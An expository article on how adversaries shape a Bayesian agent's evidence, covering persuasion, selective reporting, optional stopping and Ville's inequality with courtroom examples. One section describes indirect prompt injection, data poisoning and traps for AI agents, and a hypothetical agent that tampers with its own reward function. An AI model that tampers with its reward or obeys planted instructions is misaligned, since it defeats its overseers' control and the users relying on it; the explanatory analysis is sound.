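# How adversaries exploit an agent's prior by engineering its evidence

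## What it means to engineer an agent's evidence

An agent here is anything that holds beliefs about the world and acts on them, such as a judge, a regulator or an AI system. Most agents observe only a small part of the world, and often someone else decides which part. Evidence engineering means deliberately shaping what an agent observes to change what it believes or does. Economists study it mainly as persuasion, and computer scientists mainly as an attack on systems that learn from data. The most precise results concern agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because one can calculate exactly how much a given piece of evidence will change their beliefs.

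### Bayes' rule in odds form

Before it sees the evidence, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. It also has likelihoods: for each hypothesis, the probability that this evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The probability it holds afterwards is its posterior. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, give the relation for two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $e$ in terms of odds:

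$$\frac{P(H_1\mid e)}{P(H_2\mid e)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e\mid H_1)}{P(e\mid H_2)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which also goes by the name of Bayes factor, as in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*.

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.3 to a defendant's guilt, or odds of 3 to 7. A forensic test comes back positive for 80% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the judge's odds to 12 to 7, which is a posterior probability of 12/19, or about 0.63. She will now convict if her rule is to do so whenever guilt is at least as probable as innocence.

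The likelihood ratio of 4 in this calculation depends on how the judge thinks test results come about. If the prosecutor would have produced a positive result whoever was on trial, the ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 0.3, even though the judge sees the same report.

### The adversary's four powers

An adversary is an actor that influences what the agent observes in order to change its beliefs or actions. In models of persuasion, the adversary is the sender and the agent is the receiver. Adversaries include advertisers and lobbyists, and need not be malicious. An adversary may have any of four powers.

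An adversary can engineer an agent's evidence by choosing which experiment to run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that chooses the first animal tests of a new drug, the results of which influence whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves testing on humans. Another of its examples is a news channel that selects the questions for an electoral debate. Even if the company reports every result in full, its choice of tests determines what the regulator can learn.

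An adversary can choose which true results to show an agent. For example, a tenant looking for a new flat might hand over two warm references from former landlords and withhold a third that is less favorable. A filter is the rule an adversary uses to decide which true facts reach the agent.

An adversary can delete, copy or falsify records. A restaurant owner with access to the review page could remove a complaint, post a compliment twice or invent a review. Deletion and copying alone can change a reader's belief substantially. If the page has two favourable reviews with a likelihood ratio of 2 each and two unfavourable ones with a ratio of 1/2 each, they cancel out, and a reader with a prior of 0.3 that the food is good stays at 0.3. If the owner deletes one complaint and duplicates one compliment, the product becomes 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 4, which raises the reader's probability to 0.63. *Poisoning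 Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies attacks that use only genuine records and make few changes to avoid detection. Deletion is similar to filtering, but a reader of references knows that somebody picked them, while a reader of a database usually assumes it is complete.

Lastly, the adversary can build the surroundings that produce the agent's observations. For example, a café owner can pay friends to queue outside. Passers-by see a real queue, and no record is false.

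### Steering and harming

An adversary steers an agent when the evidence it engineers gets the agent to act as the adversary wants. It harms the agent when the agent does worse on average than it would have done without the evidence. This average is taken over the true frequencies, which are how often each hypothesis holds in cases of this sort and how often each piece of evidence turns up when that hypothesis holds. A judge who follows good evidence and convicts one innocent person has therefore made a mistake, but nobody has harmed her in this sense.

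*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the field's best-known example of engineered evidence. A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A result pointing to guilt therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into even odds, just enough for the judge to convict.

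Out of 100 defendants the judge convicts 60: all 30 who are guilty, and 30 of the 70 who are not. With no investigation she would have acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has plainly steered her, and she knew throughout that he had designed the investigation to maximise convictions. Yet she is right in 70 cases out of 100, exactly as often as if she had acquitted everyone unheard. By her own standard she has lost nothing. (The 30 innocent people she convicted might weigh matters differently, but her payoff in the model counts both kinds of error equally.)

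### Three weaknesses

The prosecutor exploits a correct prior that lies near a decision threshold. At 0.3 the judge needs only modest evidence to reach 0.5, so the investigation can implicate many innocent people and still persuade her. If only one defendant in 100 were guilty, a result pointing to guilt would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to bring her to 0.5. The investigation could then implicate only one innocent defendant in 99, and the conviction rate would be 2% instead of 60%. An adversary can use this weakness only to steer the judge's decisions. She is an informed agent, meaning that her likelihoods correctly include the adversary's way of producing the evidence, and an informed agent with a correct prior cannot expect to lose by evidence that it is free to ignore.

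A prior that differs from the true frequencies is a more serious problem, because even honest evidence, reported in full, can then make the judge's decisions worse. Suppose the investigation is the same and she still understands it perfectly, but only 10 defendants in 100 are guilty while she believes that 30 are. Without evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 90 times. With it, she convicts the 10 guilty defendants and about 39 of the 90 innocent ones, so she is right only 61 times.

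An error in the other direction helps the judge. If 50 in 100 defendants are guilty and she believes that 30 are, she would be right 50 times by acquitting everyone and about 79 times by following the investigation. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, find a similar asymmetry for a receiver who knows how often each of two facts holds but overlooks the dependency between them. In their preprint, *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), they conclude that the error favours the sender when the receiver overestimates how likely the two parties are to want the same action and underestimates how likely their interests are to conflict, while the opposite error favours the receiver. In the courtroom, both parties want a conviction when the defendant is guilty, so the judge is at risk when she overestimates guilt.

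An adversary can gain from engineering an agent's evidence even when the agent's mistaken prior already suits it. Alonso and Câmara give an example in which a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, whose benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat, an enthusiast, gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. His effort equals the benefit he expects, which is 1.7. The politician expects that a study revealing the exact benefit would lower his effort to 1.1 on average, so she commissions a pilot study that establishes only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it is not, he rules out that value and his effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks the second outcome is 90% likely, so she expects an average effort of 1.8, compared with 1.7 without a study.

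If the politician's probabilities are the true frequencies, the study lowers the bureaucrat's average payoff from about 0.43 to 0.34. The model defines his payoff as the benefit times his effort, minus half the square of his effort. This example is not unusual. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the receiver's action equals his expectation of the state and there are at least three states, the sender can expect to gain for almost every pair of differing priors, even if her only aim is to minimise the receiver's payoff. However, she calculates that gain using her own prior, so the plan may fail if hers is the prior that is wrong.

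A judge with the correct prior of 0.3 can still be misled if her likelihoods ignore the adversary. Suppose the prosecutor runs the earlier forensic test, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, on five independent samples and shows her one positive result if he gets any. A guilty defendant almost always yields at least one positive, but an innocent one does too with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The result she sees therefore has a true likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A judge who knew how the result was selected would move from 0.3 to 0.39 and acquit.

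A naive agent updates as if nobody had selected or altered its evidence. A naive judge therefore applies the likelihood ratio of 4, arrives at a 0.63 probability of guilt and convicts. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts the 30 who are guilty and about 47 of the 70 who are innocent, so she is right about 53 times. She would have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone. Each result she saw was genuine and her arithmetic was correct, but her model was misspecified because its hypotheses and likelihoods left out the process that produced her evidence. Carreau and colleagues attack this type of agent, which they call an "oblivious Bayesian" and whose prior and likelihoods both leave out the attacker.

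Some departures from correct updating are harmless in this respect. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) prove that persuasion cannot lower the true expected payoff of a receiver who moves only a fixed fraction of the way from a correct prior to the correct posterior, as people who distrust algorithmic advice may do. A judge who moves halfway treats evidence that justifies a 0.63 probability of guilt as if it justified 0.47, and acquits. She underuses good evidence, but any evidence that gets her to convict would also justify conviction if she updated fully.

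### Attacks that work by other means

A bare assertion from a speaker with no credibility isn't usefully described as engineered evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) points out that if the prosecutor skips the investigation and claims guilt in every case, a judge who knows his policy ignores the claim and relies on her prior, which leads her to acquit every time. The claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 because he makes it whether or not the defendant is guilty. If the judge believes the prosecutor is an honest witness, the same lie changes her belief, and it then belongs in the same category as falsified records.

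Adversarial examples differ from engineered evidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term for a modified input that makes a trained model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. In one well-known case, vision systems classified altered images of stop signs as speed limit signs. The alteration exploits a defect in how the classifier gets from pixels to a label, and gives a sound reasoner no grounds to believe in a speed limit. Someone who replaces the stop sign with a real speed limit sign, however, has engineered the surroundings and will fool a careful human driver as well. Data poisoning, where the adversary changes the data that a system learns from, does count as evidence engineering because it works through what the system infers.

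AI systems built on language models read instructions and information in the same stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a resource that the system will consult, such as a web page. The planted instruction can change what the system does without changing its estimate of any fact.

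A Google DeepMind study of traps for AI agents, summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, separates commands hidden in a page's code or image metadata from content that skews the agent's conclusions by sounding authoritative or emotionally charged. The second kind is engineered evidence when it skews conclusions by its choice of facts. But if rewording the same information changes the agent's answer, the attacker is exploiting a flaw in processing that an ideal Bayesian agent would not have.

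Reward tampering concerns what an agent pursues. A reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses agents that interfere with the process that computes this reward. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. This agent does the tampering rather than being its target, and it may understand its situation perfectly. The paper also covers a variant much closer to evidence engineering, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and corrupts the information that the function receives about the world. In that variant the agent fakes the evidence, and its own reward function takes the place of the naive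 observer.

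## The limit on misleading an agent that knows how its evidence is produced

An informed agent can change its mind with every observation, but it cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. If a judge expected tomorrow's test to make her more confident of guilt, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. This limits how often an adversary can convince her of a claim, and the limit is much tighter when the claim is false.

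### The expected posterior equals the prior

Take a hypothesis $H$ and every piece of evidence $e$ that might turn up. Weight each possible posterior by the probability that the agent gives to the evidence leading to it:

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H\mid e)=\sum_e P(H\text{ and }e)=P(H)$$

The judge with a prior of 0.3 expects the earlier forensic test to come back positive with probability 0.38, which would raise her belief to 0.63. A negative result, with probability 0.62, would lower it to about 0.10. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, is her prior of 0.3.

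The same holds at every later step, so her posteriors form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value.

A low belief can only rarely rise to a high one, because probabilities are never negative. If the posterior is at least $c$ with probability $q$, those cases contribute at least $cq$ to the average posterior. That average equals the prior $p$, so $q$ is at most $p/c$. This bound is Markov's inequality, and the prosecutor reaches it exactly by obtaining convictions in 60% of cases with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5.

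The $p/c$ limit applies to how often the agent expects to be convinced, so the actual frequency can be higher if the agent's prior is wrong. If 50 defendants in 100 are guilty but the judge believes that 30 are, the prosecutor's investigation leads the judge to convict about 71 of the 100 instead of 60. The limit also counts cases in which the agent believes the hypothesis and is right.

### The chance of promoting a false hypothesis

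Suppose the defendant is innocent, and consider the likelihood ratio in favour of guilt. Each positive test multiplies it by 4 and each negative test divides it by 4. An innocent defendant tests positive 20% of the time, so the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. The numbers don't matter here. For any false hypothesis $F$ and true hypothesis $T$,

$$\sum_x P(x\mid T)\,\frac{P(x\mid F)}{P(x\mid T)}=\sum_x P(x\mid F)\le 1$$

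The sum runs over the observations possible under $T$, and it equals 1 unless $F$ allows some observation that $T$ rules out. The ratio in favour of a falsehood therefore starts at 1 and is a non-negative martingale, or a process that tends to shrink when the sum is less than 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same proof for posterior odds.

Freezing the ratio when it first reaches some number $k$ cannot raise its expected value, which is still at most 1 after any number of observations. The resulting value is at least $k$ if the ratio has reached $k$, and at least zero otherwise. So the probability of ever reaching $k$ is at most $1/k$. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

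Suppose an adversary wants to raise an agent's probability for a false hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.95. The odds must rise from 1:99 to 19:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99 = 1,881. The adversary's chance of ever succeeding is at most 1 in 1,881, or about 0.05%. By the $p/c$ limit, the agent's own probability of ever reaching 0.95 is at most 1.05%. The two bounds are consistent because the 1.05% includes 1% for the cases where the hypothesis is true and 0.05% for the cases where it is false.

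The real chance is often lower. With the forensic test, the ratio moves in factors of 4 and jumps from 1,024 to 4,096, so the judge reaches 0.95 only if positives outnumber negatives by six. For an innocent defendant that ever happens with probability 1 in 4,096, less than half the limit. De la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the whole gap. For a martingale watched for $N$ steps, they show that

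$$1 = k\,P(\text{ratio reaches }k\text{ by step }N) + V + R$$

where $V$ is the expected amount by which the ratio overshoots $k$ when it crosses, and $R$ is the expected value left in the runs that have not crossed. In the forensic example, the overshoot makes up all of the gap in the long run.

An adversary who can design the evidence can reach the limit with an observation that has a ratio of exactly $k$ if it occurs and rules the hypothesis out if it doesn't. The prosecutor's investigation is an example, with a ratio of 7/3. *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization* (2026) proves that a closely related limit cannot be improved, using a sequential version in which each step either multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor or reduces it to zero.

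Ville's inequality requires correct likelihoods but not a correct prior. For example, the prosecutor's investigation implicates three in seven innocent defendants whether 10 or 50 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prior still matters because it determines the likelihood ratio that the adversary has to reach to convince the agent of a particular falsehood.

The limit also depends on how many false hypotheses the agent takes seriously, since an adversary may not care which of them it comes to believe. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge’s law*, treats all the false hypotheses as one and shows that the probability of the true hypothesis's posterior ever falling to $p$ is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the prior odds against that hypothesis. With two equally probable hypotheses, the probability that the true one ever falls to 1% is at most 1 in 99. With 20, the prior odds against the true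 one are 19 to 1, and the limit rises to about 19%.

### Choosing the next experiment and when to stop

An adversary who reports everything can still choose what to test next and when to stop, but neither choice breaks the limit. Whichever experiment the adversary picks after seeing the results so far, the expected multiplier for a false hypothesis is at most 1, so the product of the multipliers obeys Ville's inequality. The inequality applies to the highest value the product ever reaches, so it holds even if the adversary stops at that peak.

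*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) explains this limit through betting. The likelihood ratio is the capital of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the true hypothesis at odds that are fair under that hypothesis. He can choose each bet after seeing the result of the last and stop whenever he likes, but he cannot borrow. No such strategy gives him an expected profit. The ban on borrowing corresponds to the likelihood ratio never being negative, which is also why the optional stopping theorem in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) places no restriction on the stopping rule.

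An adversary does gain from choosing when to stop collecting evidence. Suppose the prosecutor keeps ordering independent forensic tests, reports them all, and stops as soon as positives outnumber negatives. The judge, whose prior probability of guilt is 0.3, will then convict. If he can continue indefinitely, he convicts every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in four, compared with one in five if he ran a single test. Out of 100 defendants, he gets 47.5 convictions on average instead of 38. But the judge also benefits, because she reaches the right verdict in 82.5 cases on average instead of 80. She doesn't need to know his stopping rule, because his decision to stop depends only on results that she has also seen.

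Other ways of weighing evidence lack this protection. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect, and researchers often announce an effect when it falls below 0.05. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports simulated studies of an effect that did not exist, in which the researcher checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. The researcher announced an effect in 37.6% of these studies. With a measure of evidence that obeys Ville's inequality, the figure was 2.2%.

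The limit holds even if the adversary knows that the defendant is innocent when he chooses the next test. The judge might miss what his choice reveals, but an innocent defendant's results still have an expected multiplier of 1. The limit no longer holds if he knows how the test will come out. For example, he could test the samples privately and order official tests only on those that came out positive. He could then report every official result in full and still mislead the judge.

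### Hidden results

The naive judge in the earlier example sees one positive result from a prosecutor who ran five tests, and applies a likelihood ratio of 4. If she saw every result, the probability that an innocent defendant's ratio ever reached 4 would be at most 25%. Because the prosecutor picks which result she sees, the ratio reaches 4 for 67% of innocent defendants. Its expected value for them is therefore at least 0.67 × 4, or about 2.7, which exceeds its starting value of 1. The ratio she calculates is then no longer a martingale, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it.

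She loses her protection if the prosecutor can run more tests. He needs six positives and no visible negatives to raise her belief in the defendant's guilt from 0.01 to 0.95. An innocent defendant tests positive one time in five, so the prosecutor needs about 30 tests on average, and he is certain to succeed if he can keep testing. If he reported every result, his chance of ever reaching 0.95 would be 1 in 4,096.

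An adversary who selects evidence misleads the agent by hiding the rest. Senn (2008) discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's point that a posterior already takes account of all the data, so it makes no difference whether someone chose the question before or after looking at them. A prosecutor who hands over 30 results and draws attention to six gains nothing against a judge who uses all 30. Shafer's betting rules similarly require someone who makes several separate bets against the same forecaster to report the total, not only the winning bets.

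An informed judge gives the selected result its true ratio of about 1.5. Her ratio then has an expected value of 1 when the defendant is innocent, so the limit applies to her even though she cannot see the hidden results.

### Priors that lead to a foregone conclusion

The derivation of the martingale property adds up probabilities over everything the agent might observe. If there are infinitely many possible observations, this requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite collection of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Some theories of rational belief, including those of Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, require the rule only for finite collections.

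Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, show that an agent with merely finitely additive probabilities can face an experiment that is certain to raise its belief in a hypothesis, whatever the outcome. For example, an agent might think that machines A and B are equally likely to have produced a number. Machine A produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Machine B is equally likely to produce any positive whole number, so the agent must give each number a probability of zero under B. Any number the agent sees has a positive probability under A and zero probability under B, so the agent becomes certain that A produced it. An adversary can therefore make the agent believe in A by showing it the number.

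Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, examine what happens to such agents in the long run. An agent with countably additive probabilities is certain that, with enough data, its posterior will converge to the truth about any hypothesis that the full sequence of data would settle. An agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive may assign a positive probability to ending up certain of a falsehood. Gong and colleagues stress that the agent could not distinguish this outcome from having reached the truth.

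The machines are a problem only for an agent that can register infinitely many different numbers. If the agent's display shows every number above a million as "over a million", machine B almost always produces that reading, and the agent can learn from it. For agents with finite sensors, a hypothesis that covers many possibilities is a more pressing problem.

### Hypotheses that cover many possibilities

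Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it specifies one probability distribution over the possible observations, and composite if it allows several. "The coin is fair" is simple, and "the coin favours heads" is composite. The derivation of Ville's inequality above assumes that the true hypothesis is simple.

The limit applies to innocent defendants as a whole and can fail for a subgroup of them. Suppose a quarter of innocent defendants were bystanders at the scene, who test positive 80% of the time, while the rest were elsewhere and never do. Innocent defendants then test positive 20% of the time overall, so the judge still gives a positive result a ratio of 4, and the expected ratio for an innocent defendant is still 1. But the expected ratio for a bystander is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 3.25, and his ratio reaches 4 with probability 80%, far above the 25% that the limit allows. A prosecutor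 could exploit this by charging only bystanders, without falsifying or hiding any result. The judge would be misled because she assumes that innocent defendants come before her in the usual proportions.

How badly the limit can fail depends on $w$, the share of the true hypothesis's probability that the agent gave to the possibility that is in fact true. The agent's probability for the data under that hypothesis is at least $w$ times what it would be under the actual possibility alone. So the ratio for the falsehood is at most $1/w$ times what it would be under the actual possibility alone, and the probability that it ever reaches $k$ is at most $1/(wk)$. For a bystander $w$ is 1/4, so the limit gives him no protection at $k=4$, but at $k=1{,}881$ it is still only 0.2%.

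If $w$ is zero, this argument gives no limit. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) simulates online experiments that compare two versions of a product, using a flat prior, which treats all sizes of difference alike and gives no weight to a difference of exactly zero. The experimenter stops and declares the new version the winner as soon as the posterior probability that it is better passes 95%. When the two versions are equally good, this happens in 30.3% of experiments, with a maximum of 5,000 observations per version. Under a flat prior, this posterior probability is 1 minus the one-sided p-value, and Fowlie notes that someone who keeps sampling will eventually get a p-value as small as they like. An adversary who can sample indefinitely is therefore certain to pass the 95% threshold.

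When Schultzberg and Frånberg instead tested "exactly no difference" as a simple hypothesis, and stopped only at a likelihood ratio of 20 against it, false winners fell to between 1.6% and 1.9%. This protects the agent from believing in an effect that doesn't exist. It is harder to stop the agent from wrongly concluding that there is no effect, because "there is some effect" is a composite hypothesis and the limit holds only on average over the effect sizes in the prior. A manufacturer who wants a regulator to conclude that a drug has no side effect is therefore most likely to succeed when the side effect is real but small, since the data then look much as they would if there were none.

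De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show how much this averaging matters. They simulated trials of a fertiliser and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When they drew the fertiliser's effect from the agent's prior, the posterior odds were calibrated, so among trials that ended at 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, it was true about ten times as often as it was false. When they instead fixed the effect at 30 centimetres of extra growth, the odds were only slightly off if the sample size was set in advance. But with optional stopping, the posterior odds in trials that stopped early were considerably higher than the true odds.

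An agent that believes its prior can reply that it never expected the effect to be exactly 30 centimetres. But many agents use priors chosen for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald point out that a standard default prior, applied to a crop two metres tall, gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a new fertiliser will add six metres to its average height. Few farmers would think this so likely, and a limit that holds on average over such a prior gives them little protection against an adversary who knows roughly what fertiliser does.

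## Choosing the experiment: Bayesian persuasion

An adversary that cannot hide or falsify a result can still choose which experiment to run. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of how this adversary, called the sender, can benefit from that choice. It assumes the agent hardest to exploit, one that shares the sender's prior, knows which experiment the sender chose, sees the full result and updates correctly. The sender can often gain even then, and the theory gives the exact amount.

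### What the sender controls

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, an experiment is a list of possible results, with a probability for each result in each state of the world. The experiment affects the receiver only through the posterior beliefs it produces. The sender can therefore first decide how often the receiver should end up with each belief, then find an experiment that produces those frequencies.

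The posteriors must average to the prior, as they do for any informed agent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that there is no other constraint. Suppose the sender wants the receiver to reach the belief $\mu_s$ with probability $\tau_s$, and these beliefs average to the prior $\mu_0$. The experiment that achieves this gives result $s$ in state $\omega$ with probability

$$\pi(s\mid\omega)=\frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

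The prosecutor wants the judge's belief in guilt to reach 0.5, the lowest level at which she convicts, as often as possible. Her prior is 0.3, so he can raise her belief to 0.5 in 60% of cases if it falls to 0 in the other 40%. By the formula, his investigation then leads to an accusation with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent.

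When the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If the investigation ever cleared a guilty defendant, the prosecutor could accuse that defendant too, and his accusations would become more frequent and more convincing. When the judge convicts, she is indifferent between the two verdicts. If an accusation more than barely persuaded her, the prosecutor could accuse a few more innocent people without losing a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both patterns are general. If an optimal experiment leads the receiver to the action the sender likes least, she is certain that this action is right. If it leaves her uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, except in some special cases.

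### Finding the best experiment on a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow use a graph to find the sender's best result. The horizontal axis shows the probability of guilt the receiver assigns, from 0 to 1. The vertical axis shows the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on that belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, so his curve is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

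An experiment with two possible results corresponds to two points on this curve. The sender's average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior, because the probabilities that average the two beliefs to the prior also average the two payoffs. The sender therefore chooses the two points whose line is highest at the prior. Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the original. It looks like a string pulled taut over the curve. Economists call this method concavification.

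The prosecutor's string rises in a straight line from the origin to the top of the step at 0.5, then runs flat. Above the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, his conviction rate. If the judge convicted only at 0.9, the string would reach the top at 0.9, and its height above 0.3 would be 1/3. (Both numbers equal the $p/c$ limit on how often an informed agent's belief can rise from $p$ to $c$.)

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives an example with three actions. A head of state wants a firm to invest in her country. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to her, if it believes the probability that the economy is good is at least 3/4. It makes a small investment, worth 1 to her, if that probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and invests nothing if it is lower. The firm's prior is 1/2, so without further evidence it makes the small investment.

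The leader's curve has steps at 1/4 and 3/4. The string touches the top of each step, and its height halfway between them is 1.5. To achieve this average, the leader commissions a central bank report that is favourable with probability 3/4 if the economy is good and 1/4 if it is bad. The report moves the firm's belief to 3/4 or 1/4, equally often. Unlike the prosecutor, the leader does not let bad news push the belief down to 0, because a firm at 1/4 still makes the small investment.

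A sender gains from persuasion when the string lies above the curve at the prior. The sender can never gain if the curve is concave everywhere, so it does best to reveal nothing, while a convex curve makes it best to reveal everything. Most curves are neither, so Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that needs no graph. The sender gains if it would want to share some information it might have, and the receiver strictly prefers her current action, so that a slight change in belief would not alter it. The sender can then choose an experiment that occasionally raises her belief by a large and useful amount and otherwise lowers it slightly, which does no harm. At 0.3 the judge already acquits, so the prosecutor loses nothing when an investigation makes the judge more doubtful of guilt.

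When the receiver has a limited number of actions, she strictly prefers one of them at almost every prior, which can give a sender an opening. An agent that adjusts its action smoothly may offer none. If an official's effort equals the benefit he expects, a sender who shares his prior and wants only more effort cannot raise his average effort with any experiment, because the benefit he expects, averaged over the possible results, stays the same.

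### Why free evidence cannot harm an informed agent

Let $a_0$ be the action that an agent would take without any evidence, and let $u$ be its payoff. After each piece of evidence $e$ the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is at least as good as keeping to $a_0$. Averaging over the evidence gives

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\,E[u(a_0)\mid e]=E[u(a_0)]$$

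The left side is the agent's expected payoff with the evidence, and the right side is its expected payoff without it. The sender's motives are not part of the calculation. The argument requires that the agent's probabilities match the true frequencies, that the evidence takes no resources to obtain, and that seeing it does not change the payoff of any action. The agent must also maximise its expected payoff, since ambiguous evidence can leave an agent that guards against the worst case worse off.

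The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100 with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so she gains nothing from it. At a belief $\mu$ in guilt, she expects to be right with probability $1-\mu$ if she acquits and $\mu$ if she convicts, so the graph of her best expected payoff against $\mu$ is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. The investigation moves her belief to 0 or 0.5, and both points lie on the left arm of the V. The average of two points on a straight line is also on that line, so her expected payoff stays at 0.7. She would gain only from evidence that sometimes moved her belief past 0.5, and the prosecutor has no reason to supply it.

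The same thing happens with a stricter judge. If she considers it nine times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one, she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor can then accuse at most one in 21 innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts all 30 who are guilty and about 3.3 who are not. The wrongful convictions, each counted nine times, exactly offset the 30 wrongful acquittals she avoids, so she again breaks even. But her strictness helps the innocent defendants, since a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would have convicted 30 of them.

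The guarantee is based on comparing the sender's evidence with no evidence. If the prosecutor had run the ordinary forensic test, the judge would have reached the correct verdict 80 times instead of 70. An adversary that chooses the experiment can deny an informed agent the benefit of a better one.

### When the receiver's prior is wrong

The inequality above uses the agent's own probabilities, so an agent with a wrong prior still expects to do no worse with the evidence than without it. That expectation may be mistaken. If the judge believes that 30 defendants in 100 are guilty when only 10 are, the judge decides 61 cases correctly with the prosecutor's investigation and 90 without it.

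The error doesn't need to be this large. If a fraction $g$ of defendants is guilty, following the investigation instead of acquitting everyone changes her share of correct verdicts by

$$g-\tfrac{3}{7}(1-g)$$

This is negative whenever $g$ is below 0.3. At $g=0.25$ she decides about 68 cases correctly instead of 75. She has no margin for error because the prosecutor designed the investigation to make her just barely willing to convict. He doesn't need to know how many defendants are guilty. Her reaction to an accusation depends on her prior, not on the true frequency, so the same investigation wins him the most convictions whatever $g$ is.

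Alonso and Câmara show how such an error persists. If two people have different priors but agree on the likelihoods, no experimental result changes the ratio between their odds. The judge's odds of guilt are 3 to 7 when the true odds are 1 to 9, so hers are about 3.9 times too high. After an accusation, her odds are even, while the true odds are 7 to 27, a probability of about 0.21. A sender who disagrees with the receiver therefore has no additional ways to move her beliefs, but the two disagree about how often each result will occur.

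Alonso and Câmara's politician exploits this second disagreement. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the pilot result that makes the bureaucrat work harder, while he gives it only 0.6. By his estimate, the study leaves his average effort unchanged, but she expects it to rise. In settings like this, the sender's best experiment is always one whose favorable results she considers more likely than the receiver does.

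Her plan depends on the project's benefit having three possible values. If there were only two and the bureaucrat overestimated the chance of the higher one, she would expect any informative study to reduce his effort on average. Disagreement also doesn't help a sender whose aims are sufficiently opposed to the receiver's. Alonso and Câmara give a two-state example in which the receiver's best action rises with the state while the sender's preferred action falls steeply. Any result that moves the receiver moves him in the wrong direction for the sender, whatever their priors.

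The receiver who overlooks the dependence between two facts also has a wrong prior. In an example from Senkov and Kerman, a company asks a consultant whether to continue a project. The company cares only whether the project is profitable, and the consultant only whether it is sustainable. Sustainable projects are more likely than others to be profitable, but the company treats the two facts as independent. The last column of the table adds a case in which sustainable projects are less likely to be profitable but the overall frequencies are the same.

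| Project | True probability in Senkov and Kerman's example | Company's belief | True probability if the dependence is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable, profitable | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| Sustainable, loss-making | 0.20 | 0.245 | 0.30 |
| Unsustainable, profitable | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.25 |
| Unsustainable, loss-making | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.40 |

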